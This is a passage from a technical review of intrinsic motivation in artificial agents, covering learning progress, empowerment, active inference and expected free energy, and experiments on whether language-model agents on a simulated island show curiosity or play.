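As noted earlier, learning progress cannot be calculated from beliefs alone. A simple version, which Belikov gives as an approximation, compares the prediction errors before and after an update:

$$r = |s - \hat s_{\text{old}}| - |s - \hat s_{\text{new}}|.$$

Suppose two agents are rewarded for reducing their prediction error, and both watch a lamp that is always on. They code "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, and both start with a prediction of ½. After each look, the slow learner corrects 10% of its error and the fast learner corrects 90%. The slow learner's rewards are 0.05, then 0.045, and so on, while the fast learner's are 0.45, then 0.045, and so on. Both totals approach 0.5 if the agents keep looking. But if another activity offers a steady reward of 0.1 per visit, the fast learner looks at the lamp once before leaving, and the slow learner ignores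 it.

The learner can also affect whether the drive resists noise. Suppose a fair coin replaces the lamp, and the agents measure their progress on the toss they have just learned from. The slow learner then receives an average reward of 0.05 per toss forever, and the fast learner 0.45, although neither is getting better at predicting the coin. This is the noisy-television problem again. A learner that averages all the tosses so far makes smaller and smaller corrections, so by the hundredth toss its reward is only about 0.005. Testing the predictions from before and after learning on a fresh toss, as Csaky's formula does, removes the false reward.

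Some learners can never make progress on things that others learn easily. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. A predictor that adds up the effects of the switches can do no better than a probability of ½, so the agent gets no more reward from watching the light than from watching coin tosses. A network with an additional layer can learn the rule and would earn a reward for doing so. Improving the learner therefore changes which parts of the world attract the agent.

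### Rewards that shift

Aubret and colleagues describe an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. Many intrinsic rewards do depend on it, which causes problems for reinforcement learning. Q-learning, for example, estimates what each action is worth, and normally relies on the same action in the same state earning the same average reward over time.

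The count-based novelty reward of $1/\sqrt{N}$ falls to 0.1 by the hundredth visit to a place, but its average over all hundred visits is 0.19. An agent that estimates the reward by averaging its experience will overrate the place by almost a factor of two. If it gives more weight to recent visits, its estimate is more up to date but also more sensitive to chance. Many algorithms also store past experiences and learn from them again later, so they have to recalculate the old rewards or learn from outdated ones.

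An agent that scores plans from its current beliefs avoids this problem because it recomputes the scores at every step. True empowerment also avoids it if the world's rules do not change, since each state then has a fixed value. But if a network estimates empowerment, the reward shifts while the network is learning.

Rescaling the rewards can keep them from fading, but it can also hide a decline in novelty. Suppose three episodes have novelty scores of 10, 20 and 30, and three later ones have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the program rescales each batch by its own average and spread, both batches produce the same rewards. Belikov warns that an agent trained this way can continue to receive clear rewards while it explores less and less.

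### Acting with open or closed eyes

The original form of empowerment is open-loop, meaning it considers only fixed sequences of actions. A closed-loop version lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far, and the two versions can rank the same places differently.

Suppose someone randomly rewires a room's two buttons to its two lamps before every visit, and a sign inside shows the current wiring. An agent that has to choose its button before entering has an empowerment of 0 bits, while one that can read the sign first has 1 bit. In another room, where the buttons work nine times in ten, both agents have 0.53 bits. The agent that chooses before entering therefore prefers the room with the more reliable buttons, and the agent that can read the sign first prefers the room with the sign.

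Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this with a narrow corridor that led to an open square patterned like a chessboard. On half of the square's cells the agent could safely move only left or right, and on the other half only up or down. Any other action sent it to a trap that was hard to leave. Safe moves sometimes failed, so an agent that did not look soon lost track of which kind of cell it was on. Open-loop empowerment was low throughout the square and fell as the action sequences got longer, so an agent seeking it would stay in the corridor.

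Gregor and colleagues' closed-loop agent learned to reach many different parts of the square. Each skill it practised was a policy that reacted to what the agent saw. As in DIAYN, the reward depended on how well a network could guess which skill the agent was using, but here the network judged by the final state rather than the states along the way. Gregor and colleagues also proposed a version without an explicit set of skills. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, shows that this version's reward is biased when the environment involves chance, so the agent can end up with less control than it could have.

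Another difficulty arises when the agent can react to what it observes, because its actions can then match the world without affecting it. In Belikov's example, a dealer lays out cards, and a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, anyone can work out the ten waves by looking at the table. If red and black are equally likely, the mutual information between the waves and the final state is 10 bits, even though the robot has changed nothing. A second formula counts only the variety in the robot's actions that its observations do not explain, and gives 0 bits. But a robot that writes random symbols in a notebook gets the maximum score under both formulas.

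*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses a closed-loop measure called directed information. At each step, it counts only the information that the actions so far give about the next state beyond what the earlier states gave. The cards would add nothing to this total, since the dealer draws each one regardless of how the robot waved.

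### How independent each drive is

| Drive | What determines its value | Independent of the machinery? |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, predictive information, open-loop empowerment | Beliefs about the consequences of actions | Yes, in definition |
| Closed-loop empowerment | These beliefs, and the policies available to the agent | In part |
| State entropy, maximum occupancy | The world, and the agent's own policy | In part |
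| Prediction error, count-based novelty | A prediction or count, and the features it uses | In part |
| Learning progress, compression progress | How a particular learner changes | Hardly |
| Random network distillation | How well one network has learned to copy another | Hardly |

For the drives in the first row, exact inference provides a standard for judging other methods. If a faster method gives the unknown lamp a value of 0.47 bits, we can calculate its error, and reducing that error brings the agent closer to the behaviour the drive specifies. Information gain still restricts the choice of method, because the agent has to remain uncertain about how its world works.

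Learning progress has no comparable standard. The slow and fast learners both measured their own progress correctly but differed on whether the lamp was worth visiting. Improving such an agent's learner therefore also changes what the agent finds interesting.

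## Is active inference an exception?

Most of the drives described so far can score a plan without specifying how the agent forms beliefs or picks an action. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, specifies how the agent does all three. Its supporters hold that its way of scoring plans follows from the same principle as its way of forming beliefs. If they are right, nobody can replace the drive and keep the rest of the theory.

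### One principle for perception and action

The argument for active inference starts from survival. An animal can live only within a narrow range of temperatures, energy levels and so on, so it has to avoid observations that would be surprising for an animal of its kind. It cannot easily calculate how surprising an observation is, because it would have to add up every hidden cause that could have produced it. But it can calculate variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split this quantity into two terms. For a hidden cause $e$, an observation $s$ and an approximate belief $r(e)$,

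$$F = \underbrace{D\big(r(e)\,\|\,q(e)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log_2 q(s \mid e)\right]}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

Complexity measures how far the agent's belief has moved from its prior, and accuracy measures how well the new belief explains the observation. The coin from the drawer has just landed heads, which has a surprise of $-\log_2 \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.415$ bits. If the agent ignores the toss and keeps its belief that the coin is two-headed at ½, its free energy is $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ bits. If it becomes certain, its free energy is $1 + 0 = 1$ bit. Bayes' rule gives a belief of ⅔ and a free energy of $0.082 + 0.333 = 0.415$ bits, which is the minimum and equals the surprise.

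In active inference, perception lowers free energy by changing the agent's beliefs. Action can also lower it by changing what the agent observes, as when a cold animal moves into the sun.

Plans need a further step because their observations lie in the future. As Millidge and colleagues recount the usual argument, everything about such an agent changes to minimise free energy, including its beliefs about its own plans. If it expected to choose plans that raised its free energy, it would not be that kind of agent, so it must expect to choose the plans with the lowest expected free energy.

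This result would be impressive if it held, because curiosity would come from the same principle as perception, whereas other approaches often add a curiosity bonus to an existing objective. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) also links expected free energy to two established standards of good choice, Bayesian decision theory for obtaining outcomes and optimal experimental design for obtaining information. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function".

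### Expected free energy, term by term

In the notation used so far, the expected free energy of a plan $a$ is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{H(S \mid E, a)}_{\text{ambiguity}} \;-\; \underbrace{I(S;\Theta \mid a)}_{\text{information gain}} \;+\; \underbrace{D\big(q(s \mid a)\,\|\,p^{\text{d}}(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}}.$$

The agent prefers plans with a low $G$. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about future observations $S$ that would remain if the agent knew the hidden states $E$. Information gain is about the parameters $\Theta$, as in the knowledge-seeking agents. Risk is how far the predicted observations diverge from a desired distribution $p^{\text{d}}$.

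Not every version has all three terms. Biehl and colleagues reconstruct a 2015 model by Friston and others that has only ambiguity and risk. Its agent is built with the correct model of its environment and sensors, so it has no parameters to learn. Friston and colleagues added the third term, information gain, in 2017.

Ambiguity and information gain are intrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, since both depend only on probabilities. Risk is extrinsic if a designer chooses the desired outcomes. However, *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* points out that the theory does not need a separate list of preferences. In one formulation, the target is the agent's own predictive model, averaged over its actions. Risk would then pass the label-swapping test, as does the preference of the robot that favored "warm" only because it had usually been warm.

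The next table scores the three rooms on the two intrinsic terms. The score, in bits, is information gain minus ambiguity, so higher is better.

| Room | Ambiguity | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise room, flicker in the sensor | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Noise room, flicker in the light itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown-lamp room | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Button room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the flicker is sensor noise, knowing the state of the room does not help the agent predict what it will see, so the ambiguity is 1 bit. If the light itself goes on and off and the sensor reports it correctly, the state determines the observation, so the ambiguity is zero and the score rises from −1 to 0. The agent sees the same random sequence in both cases, but its preference depends on whether the randomness in its model comes from the sensor or the environment. That distinction did not affect information gain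 or empowerment in this example.

The unknown lamp's score also depends on the model. It is +1 only if the model represents the lamp's setting as a parameter of the environment. If the model represents the setting as another hidden state, there is no parameter to learn and the score is 0.

A designer who wanted an agent without preferences could also keep the risk term and make the desired distribution flat, which has a different effect from leaving the term out. The three rooms offer eight possible readings, so the risk is $3 - H(S \mid a)$ bits, which favours varied observations. The unknown lamp now scores $1 - 2 = -1$, a light that really flickers $0 - 2 = -2$, and the button room and the noisy sensor −3 each. Once the agent knows the lamp, that room also drops to −3, and the flickering light scores highest. Each look tells the agent whether the light is on at that moment, which is information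 about a hidden state but is soon out of date. The noisy television can therefore trap an active inference agent with flat preferences if the noise is in the world and not in the sensor.

### Taking the theory apart

Biehl and colleagues asked whether active inference is ordinary variational inference applied to a suitable model. In such a model, past observations would change the agent's beliefs about its own future actions, and the agent could act by sampling from those beliefs. They could not find or construct a model that led directly to Friston's 2015 procedure, but they came close in four steps.

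1. In the usual generative model, future actions are independent of past observations, so inference cannot tell the agent what to do. Biehl and colleagues therefore build the choice of action into the model. Each plan gets a prior probability by the softmax rule, $q(a \mid m) \propto e^{\kappa \hat Q(a)}$, where the values $\hat Q$ come from the agent's exact beliefs.
2. They approximate the beliefs by a distribution with settings $\phi$, and the choice of plan by a distribution $r(a \mid \rho)$ with its own settings $\rho$. The variational free energy of the whole model is then
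$$F(\phi) + D\big(r(a \mid \rho)\,\|\,q(a \mid m)\big).$$
3. The first term depends only on $\phi$ and the second only on $\rho$, so the problem splits into two independent ones. Solving the first gives approximate beliefs that have no effect on action. Solving the second requires the exact beliefs, which the approximation was supposed to make unnecessary.
4. Active inference joins the two problems by replacing $q(a \mid m)$ with $q(a \mid \phi)$, the softmax of values calculated from the approximate beliefs. The agent now minimises
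$$F(\phi) + D\big(r(a \mid \rho)\,\|\,q(a \mid \phi)\big).$$

Because $\phi$ appears in both terms, a single minimisation produces both beliefs and actions, as supporters of active inference say. But the new quantity is not strictly a variational free energy, because the target changes with the approximation, whereas ordinary variational inference moves the approximation towards a fixed target. *Geometry of Friston's active inference* (Biehl, 2018) gives a shorter and more general derivation and puts the quantity's resemblance to a variational free energy down to "notational trickery".

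The joining step also changes less than it seems to. If $r(a \mid \rho)$ can take any shape, it can match $q(a \mid \phi)$ exactly, so the second term can be zero for any beliefs. The best beliefs are then those that minimise the first term, and the agent behaves as if it had first inferred its beliefs and then chosen an action.

The joint procedure gives a different result only when an exact match is impossible. Suppose accurate beliefs favour one plan over another by 0.8 to 0.2, but the agent can only choose evenly between them. The second term is then 0.32 bits, and the agent can reduce it by believing that the plans are more alike than the evidence suggests. Something similar can happen in Friston's full version, which treats the precision $\kappa$ as uncertain and approximates it as independent of the plan.

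The four steps need only a function that turns beliefs into values. It doesn't have to be expected free energy, and Biehl notes that even the expected sum of ordinary rewards would do. In the three rooms, with a precision of 1 and the flicker in the sensor, an agent using the intrinsic part of expected free energy goes to the unknown lamp with probability 0.67. If empowerment replaces that part, and the beliefs and minimisation stay the same, the agent goes to the button room with probability 0.79.

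Biehl and colleagues warn that, whichever drive is used, standard algorithms for variational inference may fail at the joining step because the problem is not a standard one. Gradient descent may still work.

### Does expected free energy follow from variational free energy?

The reconstruction shows that another drive would fit into active inference. A supporter could still reply that expected free energy is the only drive with a justification from the principle itself. Millidge and colleagues tested this by working out what variational free energy would look like for future observations. Leaving out the parameters and assuming exact inference, we can rearrange expected free energy as

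$$G(a) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p^{\text{d}}(s)\right] - I(S;E \mid a).$$

The first term is low when the agent expects the outcomes it prefers, and the second rewards it for learning about hidden states. Millidge and colleagues then took the formula for variational free energy, applied it to a future moment under a given plan, and averaged it over the observations the agent expects. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, is

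$$G_{\text{future}}(a) = G(a) + I(S;E \mid a).$$

The free energy of the future keeps the main property of variational free energy, since it is an upper bound on the expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, so minimising it can widen the gap between the bound and that surprise. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that curiosity is in the formula "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy.

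Suppose an agent can look at either a noisy sensor or a lamp whose state it does not know, and has no preference between "on" and "off". The first term is 1 bit for both. Expected free energy is 1 bit for the sensor and 0 for the lamp, so an agent that minimizes it looks at the lamp. The free energy of the future is 1 bit for both, so an agent that minimizes that instead has no reason to choose the lamp.

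Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. In this example it has no effect either way, but their claim can hold when the preferences are about hidden states instead of observations. If the agent has no preference about the lamp's state, looking at the lamp adds 1 bit to the free energy of the future and looking at a blank wall adds nothing, so the agent looks at the wall.

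Millidge and colleagues propose another objective, the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires. Unlike expected free energy, this reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so the agent can use one objective for perception and planning. They say that it makes the agent explore as expected free energy does, because both contain the same information-gain term. But under the assumptions above, its other term cancels the gain and leaves only the risk, $D(q(s \mid a) \,\|\, p^{\text{d}}(s))$. The noisy sensor and the unknown lamp then score the same. An information-gain term therefore does not guarantee that the agent seeks information, because the other terms may offset it.

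Friston and others have also defended expected free energy with an argument from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) argues that favouring actions with low expected free energy keeps the uncertainty of future states low, which makes the activity look purposeful. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) explains a related argument, in which expected free energy is an upper bound on surprise while a system approaches its steady state and equals surprise once the system reaches it. An observer can therefore interpret a self-organising system as approximately minimising expected free energy. This claim is about how to describe systems that already persist, and it does not require an engineer to build an agent with that drive. Millidge and colleagues add that one version of the argument starts from another free energy, which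 needs its own justification.

A different defence treats expected free energy as a prior belief about which plans the agent will follow, rather than as variational free energy moved into the future. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* takes this view, with variational inference then combining the prior with the evidence. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* likewise describes planning as the result of placing priors over paths. This clarifies the role of expected free energy but weakens the claim that the principle requires it, because variational inference works with any prior and another drive could supply one.

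The phrase "one principle" also overstates the unity of the version of the theory that plans in discrete steps. The *Mathematical Walkthrough* notes that such an agent minimises variational free energy when it perceives and a different quantity, expected free energy, when it selects an action. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) pairs them in the same way.

### Newer derivations

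Since 2025, researchers have tried to close this gap by deriving planning with expected free energy as true variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) adds four priors to the generative model. One represents the agent's preferences. The other three favour plans that keep future states varied, states that lead to predictable observations, and observations that give information about parameters. The paper proves that the variational free energy of the enlarged model equals the average expected free energy of the agent's plans, plus a penalty for changing beliefs and a constant.

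An earlier version, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), said that this kind of planning "naturally emerges" from the minimisation. In the 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that the three extra priors do not encode intuitive preferences and that they constructed them to give this result. The theorem therefore proves that some set of priors leads to expected free energy, not that variational inference requires it. The priors also depend on beliefs that the agent is still calculating, so the target again changes with the approximation, as in the reconstruction by Biehl and colleagues. An engineer could add empowerment in the same way, with a prior that gives more probability to plans with more empowerment.

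Nuijten and colleagues tested their method in three environments. The simplest was a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of its two arms and a cue, off the direct route, that showed which arm it was. Over 200 episodes, their agent always visited the cue and always found the reward. Agents with two other objectives, which lacked the information-seeking priors, never visited the cue and found the reward 48% and 52% of the time. Two existing active inference planners also found the reward every time, so the new derivation preserved the theory's information-seeking behavior but did not improve on it in this task.

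The second maze had random transitions, so the agent had to react to where it landed. The new method succeeded in every episode, while the standard planner, which scores fixed plans by expected free energy, succeeded in 61%. Nuijten and colleagues explain that a fixed plan cannot account for the agent's later ability to react to the cue. On this explanation, the gap came from the planning method rather than the drive.

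In the third environment, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine cells around it. The new method and one of the objectives without information-seeking priors both succeeded 89% of the time. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that the agent didn't need to seek information separately because ordinary navigation revealed the key and the door.

Others have unified perception and action without expected free energy. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) uses a single divergence for both. For perception, it coincides with variational free energy, and for action, it differs from an expected free energy by an entropy term. In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020), one objective shapes both the agent's actions and its internal representations, so the representations also change to help the agent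 gain information later. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) points out that the information term in that objective is only a bound on the information gain. Perception and action can therefore be put under one objective in several ways, which lead to different drives.

### Is empowerment already part of active inference?

If expected free energy already included the other drives, exchanging them would matter less. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* examines this possibility for empowerment. It quotes a 2021 claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all plans are equally risky, and supports it with a derivation of its own. The derivation starts by writing the mutual information between plans $A$ and the final observation $S$ as

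$$H(A) - H(S \mid A).$$

This is correct only if plans and observations have the same entropy, because the first term should be $H(S)$. The unknown-lamp room has four buttons that do nothing, and once the agent has found the lamp on, the room always looks the same. If the agent then presses the buttons equally often, the expression gives $2 - 0 = 2$ bits, the same as for the button room, although the agent's empowerment is zero. The derivation shows that an agent can keep many plans open while avoiding unpredictable observations, but such an agent may have no control over what it sees.

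The two drives also rank the three rooms differently. Empowerment is highest in the button room. The intrinsic part of expected free energy is highest in the room with the unknown lamp, and it is no higher in the button room than in an empty one.

*Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, argues more modestly that exploration makes an agent's beliefs more accurate, which increases its empowerment as calculated from those beliefs. It concludes that empowerment isn't needed as a separate objective. This fits the earlier case of the unknown wiring, where learning and control increased together. But once the agent knows the wiring, the intrinsic part of expected free energy gives it no reason to stay near the buttons. The paper also observes that preferences reduce the range of actions an agent will actually take, which reduces its empowerment. Minimising free energy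 can therefore increase empowerment as a side effect, but it is not a substitute for seeking empowerment.

### Biological plausibility and experiments

The claim that the parts can be exchanged mathematically is well supported for any drive that can score a plan from the agent's beliefs. This doesn't establish that the result would still be a plausible account of a brain. Supporters of active inference argue that its equations for updating beliefs resemble the firing patterns of neurons. Exchanging the drive could leave those equations unchanged, but the brain would still have to calculate the new values.

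That calculation may be much harder for some drives than for others. Expected free energy is usually a sum of one term per time step, but empowerment is not, so Mylonas had to search over distributions of action sequences separately for every state. Biehl and colleagues suggest that agents with other drives could share the biological plausibility of active inference, but in their conclusion they treat this as a condition still to be established.

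Experimental comparisons are few. In 2018, Biehl and colleagues reported first steps towards a systematic one. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), the agent driven by expected free energy visited only a small part of the grid world, as did the one driven by empowerment. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* objects that those agents could observe everything, so the ambiguity term had no effect. It also objects to treating active inference as always picking a single best plan, since a full variational treatment keeps the choice of plan as varied as the other terms allow.

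Mylonas's experiment with two uncertain food sources partly answers both objections. The food was hidden until the agent reached it, and Mylonas varied the precision of the active inference agent's choices. At a low precision of 0.5, the agent spread its time over most of the 25 cells, with an entropy of 2.7 nats out of a possible 3.2, but did not survive long. At a precision of 10, it lived longer but stayed near one food source, with an entropy of 0.7 nats. At 0.8, it survived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent and varied its actions about as much. Yet the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. Randomness in action selection alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

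The result for empowerment is harder to interpret. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, and the food sources were eight moves apart, so from one source it could not take the other into account. Mylonas did not test a ten-step horizon because of the computation it would need. The other two agents had no such limit, since their values covered the whole discounted future. The active inference agent was also the only one with an explicit preference against running out of energy.

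The experiment held the inference method fixed, but it did not test the exchange Biehl and colleagues describe. In that exchange, each drive in turn sets the prior over plans, while the joint minimisation, horizon and precision stay the same.

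## Can language-model agents have intrinsic motivations?

Researchers who start from a drive, such as empowerment or expected free energy, still need a way for the agent to form beliefs and choose actions. An agent built on a large language model can already predict in words what an action will lead to and choose an action, but it may lack a drive. Researchers have looked for a drive in such agents by leaving them without a task, and have tried to supply one by training models on rewards that don't require known correct answers.

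### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected a coding assistant, Claude Code, to a body on a simulated island. The agent received a text description of every object but no score, and it had six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Throwing the rock hard produced new cubes, but the agent had to discover this for itself.

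Each run started with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent ended its turn, a program prompted it to continue with whatever it wanted to do. Every hour the program cleared the conversation and reset the island. It kept only the agent's folder, which held a log of past events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any scripts the agent had written. The model's weights never changed, so an agent could carry information from one hour to the next only by writing it in the folder.

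Thirteen agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on the island. They stacked cubes, climbed, laid out patterns on the ground, made up sports and ran experiments. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one of them only in the last hour, and four built a tower of at least ten cubes. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of it. After the ring was restored, the agent used it as a basketball hoop and bowled at cubes with the rock. Agent 12 wrote in its notes that jumping was useless for climbing. It never got onto a platform, and instead drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours.

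Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with theories of play in people and animals, and found four signatures:

- **Self-imposed rules.** Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent's game of throwing and catching a block returned over many hours with new heights and timing rules, and eventually became juggling.
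- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, went to stand in the position of the hour hand.
- **Goals held lightly.** Agent 10 recorded fifty cycles of juggling, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less than one proper throw and catch. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules.

A language model judge scored the first ten hours of these runs alongside runs with two other Claude models. On each signature, the Opus agents accumulated about five times the score of agents using the smaller Haiku 4.5. The scores are summed over episodes, so an agent can also score higher by doing more.

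### Did the agents learn anything?

Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the thirteen agents four tasks, with an hour per task, and compared these agents with thirteen others whose notes were empty.

| Result | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Most five-block towers by one agent | 16 | 6 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
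| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Tallest single tower | Similar | Similar |

The two groups had the same model, so the difference must come from the notes. To check this, Cloos and colleagues edited the files of agent 2, which had learned to make more cubes by throwing the rock. They erased every mention of this technique and compared five runs of the edited agent with five of the original. The island's twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. Without the notes, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change.

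Agent 1 had learned to throw in the middle of a jump, which adds the speed of the jump to the throw. When the researchers erased this skill, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But when the task was to get objects onto the Spire, it got more of them there than before, presumably because it went back to carrying them up. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this kind of throw. A coding model had added the rule while writing the program.

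Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. It built taller towers after the researchers removed this belief.

These tests are good evidence that the agents learned and that their written notes stored what they learned. They are weaker evidence for play as a way of learning, because the comparison group had spent no time on the island. A third group that spent thirty hours methodically testing each command might have done just as well. The memory edits also cover only three agents, which the researchers selected.

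### The file that told them to be curious

The main doubt about the experiment is that the instructions described the behaviour the agents later showed. A file called SOUL.md described each agent as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring, and the system prompt instructed the agent to adopt this persona.

Cloos and colleagues ran five more Opus agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full instructions to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, which did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported laying out a pattern. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the file, which was not enough to produce the behaviour and apparently not necessary either.

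Removing the file still left the agents with a hint that experiments were welcome. The template for their knowledge file asked for techniques they had learned and suggested noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis.

They also still had the message telling them to continue. According to Cloos and colleagues, the model often behaved as if it had finished and waited for a reply. In runs without the hourly reset, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. Unlike the participants in Ryan and Deci's free-choice experiments, the agents could rest only until a program restarted them. The runs show which activities the agents chose when made to continue, but give little evidence of whether they would have continued on their own.

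### Is a stated drive a drive?

Under most of the definitions given earlier, an instruction to be curious is not an intrinsic motivation. Biehl and colleagues require a function that turns beliefs and a plan into a number, and a sentence about getting bored easily does not specify one. Oudeyer and Kaplan require a comparison of information that ignores what the signals mean, but an instruction works only through the meaning of its words. An agent that explores because its instructions call it curious is also like the child who does his homework because his parents insist. Baldassarre's definition by function is easier to meet, since the agents did acquire knowledge and skills without a task.

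The runs without the file are more interesting, because any disposition to explore has to come mainly from the trained model. But the behaviour does not fit any one drive very well. An agent that sought information gain would have stopped drawing ground patterns once it could place cubes reliably, but agent 12 drew them for most of its run. Before each drawing, it checked a list of what it had already made and chose something missing from the list. This looks like a preference for novelty, but the novelty lay in what each figure represented, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. To a robot that knew nothing of either subject, the two figures would differ only in how the same twelve cubes were arranged.

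Swapping labels would be a useful test here too. The text descriptions named the objects, so an agent knew that one platform was called the Spire. An experimenter could replace that name with a neutral code and see whether agents still tried to climb the platform. If they lost interest, the name was part of what had attracted them.

### The case against calling it curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents "do not explore curiously; they explore stochastically". The paper, whose authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists four ingredients that recur in the research on computational curiosity:

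1. a component that predicts the environment and can learn;
2. updates to that component from the current interaction;
3. an intrinsic reward based on how much the system improves;
4. a choice of actions that depends on this reward.

A fifth ingredient, choosing what to predict, is needed when the environment does not determine this. Amayuelas and colleagues add that a language-model agent's improvements must outlast its context window, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once.

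Amayuelas and colleagues start from the fact that a deployed model's weights do not change, so the model is a fixed function from a context to a distribution over the next word. A program can raise the randomness of the model's choices, generate many answers and pick the best, or search through a tree of possible thoughts. These methods change how the program samples from the function, but not the function itself. The researchers therefore distinguish exploration, in which an agent varies its actions and sees new things, from adaptation, in which its predictions about the environment get better.

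However, a language model's predictions can improve without a change in its weights. After reading the results of ten experiments, a model may predict the eleventh much better than before. The ideal Bayesian agents described earlier work in the same way. For the coin from the drawer, a fixed formula gives heads a probability of ¾ before any toss and 5⁄6 after one head. The agent has learned, although only the formula's input has changed. Computing a fixed function therefore doesn't distinguish a language model from a curious agent.

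Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this point. They grant that learning from context may supply the first two ingredients, and base their argument on the others. The model's predictions may improve, but expected improvement does not guide its choice of actions, and what it has learned disappears when the text leaves its context.

The island agents, which the paper does not discuss, meet more of these conditions than this suggests. Their notes survived every reset, and the memory edits show that the notes affected what they could do. They also made some real predictions. After finding that a throw during a jump went higher, agent 9 reasoned that a throw on the way down should not go as high. When it tried this, the block peaked at a height of 8.07, compared with 8.77 for the same throw from the ground. The agents also chose their own topics, though within a world the researchers had built.

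Nobody has shown that these agents have the third and fourth ingredients, a measure of how much their predictions have improved and a rule that favours the activities in which they are improving fastest. Amayuelas and colleagues make a similar criticism of Voyager, an earlier agent that plays Minecraft and stores the skills it learns. They allow that a drive could exist somewhere inside a trained network, so the right conclusion is that curiosity has not been demonstrated.

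They also propose tests that do not require looking inside the agent. In one, the agent chooses among several actions that are about equally useful for its task but differ in how much they would reveal. A curious agent should prefer the informative one, and the preference should disappear when researchers disable the intrinsic signal. In another, researchers check whether the agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps its notes and get worse after one that deletes them. The comparison of experienced and inexperienced island agents comes close to the second test, but it measured task performance rather than prediction accuracy.

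Designers have built all four ingredients into some language-model agents. Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of WorldLLM, which keeps a set of plain-English hypotheses about its environment, revises them after each observation, and chooses actions by an intrinsic reward. Prediction error worked best as the reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. A language model can thus be used to implement a drive, just as a Bayesian model or a neural network can.

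### Learning progress over goals

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, used learning progress to decide what a language-model agent should practise. The agent lives in Little-Zoo, a text-only world with a large set of goals, and the environment reports only whether it has reached the current goal. A second copy of the language model, trained separately, estimates the agent's chance of success $C(g)$ at each goal $g$. The value of practising a goal is the size of the recent change in this estimate:

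$$\mathrm{ALP}(g) = \left| C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g) \right|.$$

If the agent's estimated chance of success at a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, the goal's value is 0.3. A goal that the agent always or never reaches has a value of zero. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a value of 0.2, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. The agent mostly picks goals with probability proportional to these values, but at least a fifth of the time it picks at random.

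Earlier methods had trouble with large sets of goals. Testing the agent regularly on every goal is accurate but slow. Updating the estimate only for the goal just practised takes little computation, but it misses the effect of that practice on similar goals. A language model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, so updating the estimate for one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals. Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal in Little-Zoo, while earlier methods failed unless an expert had sorted the goals into groups. The agent also adapted when the researchers replaced goals with new ones during training.

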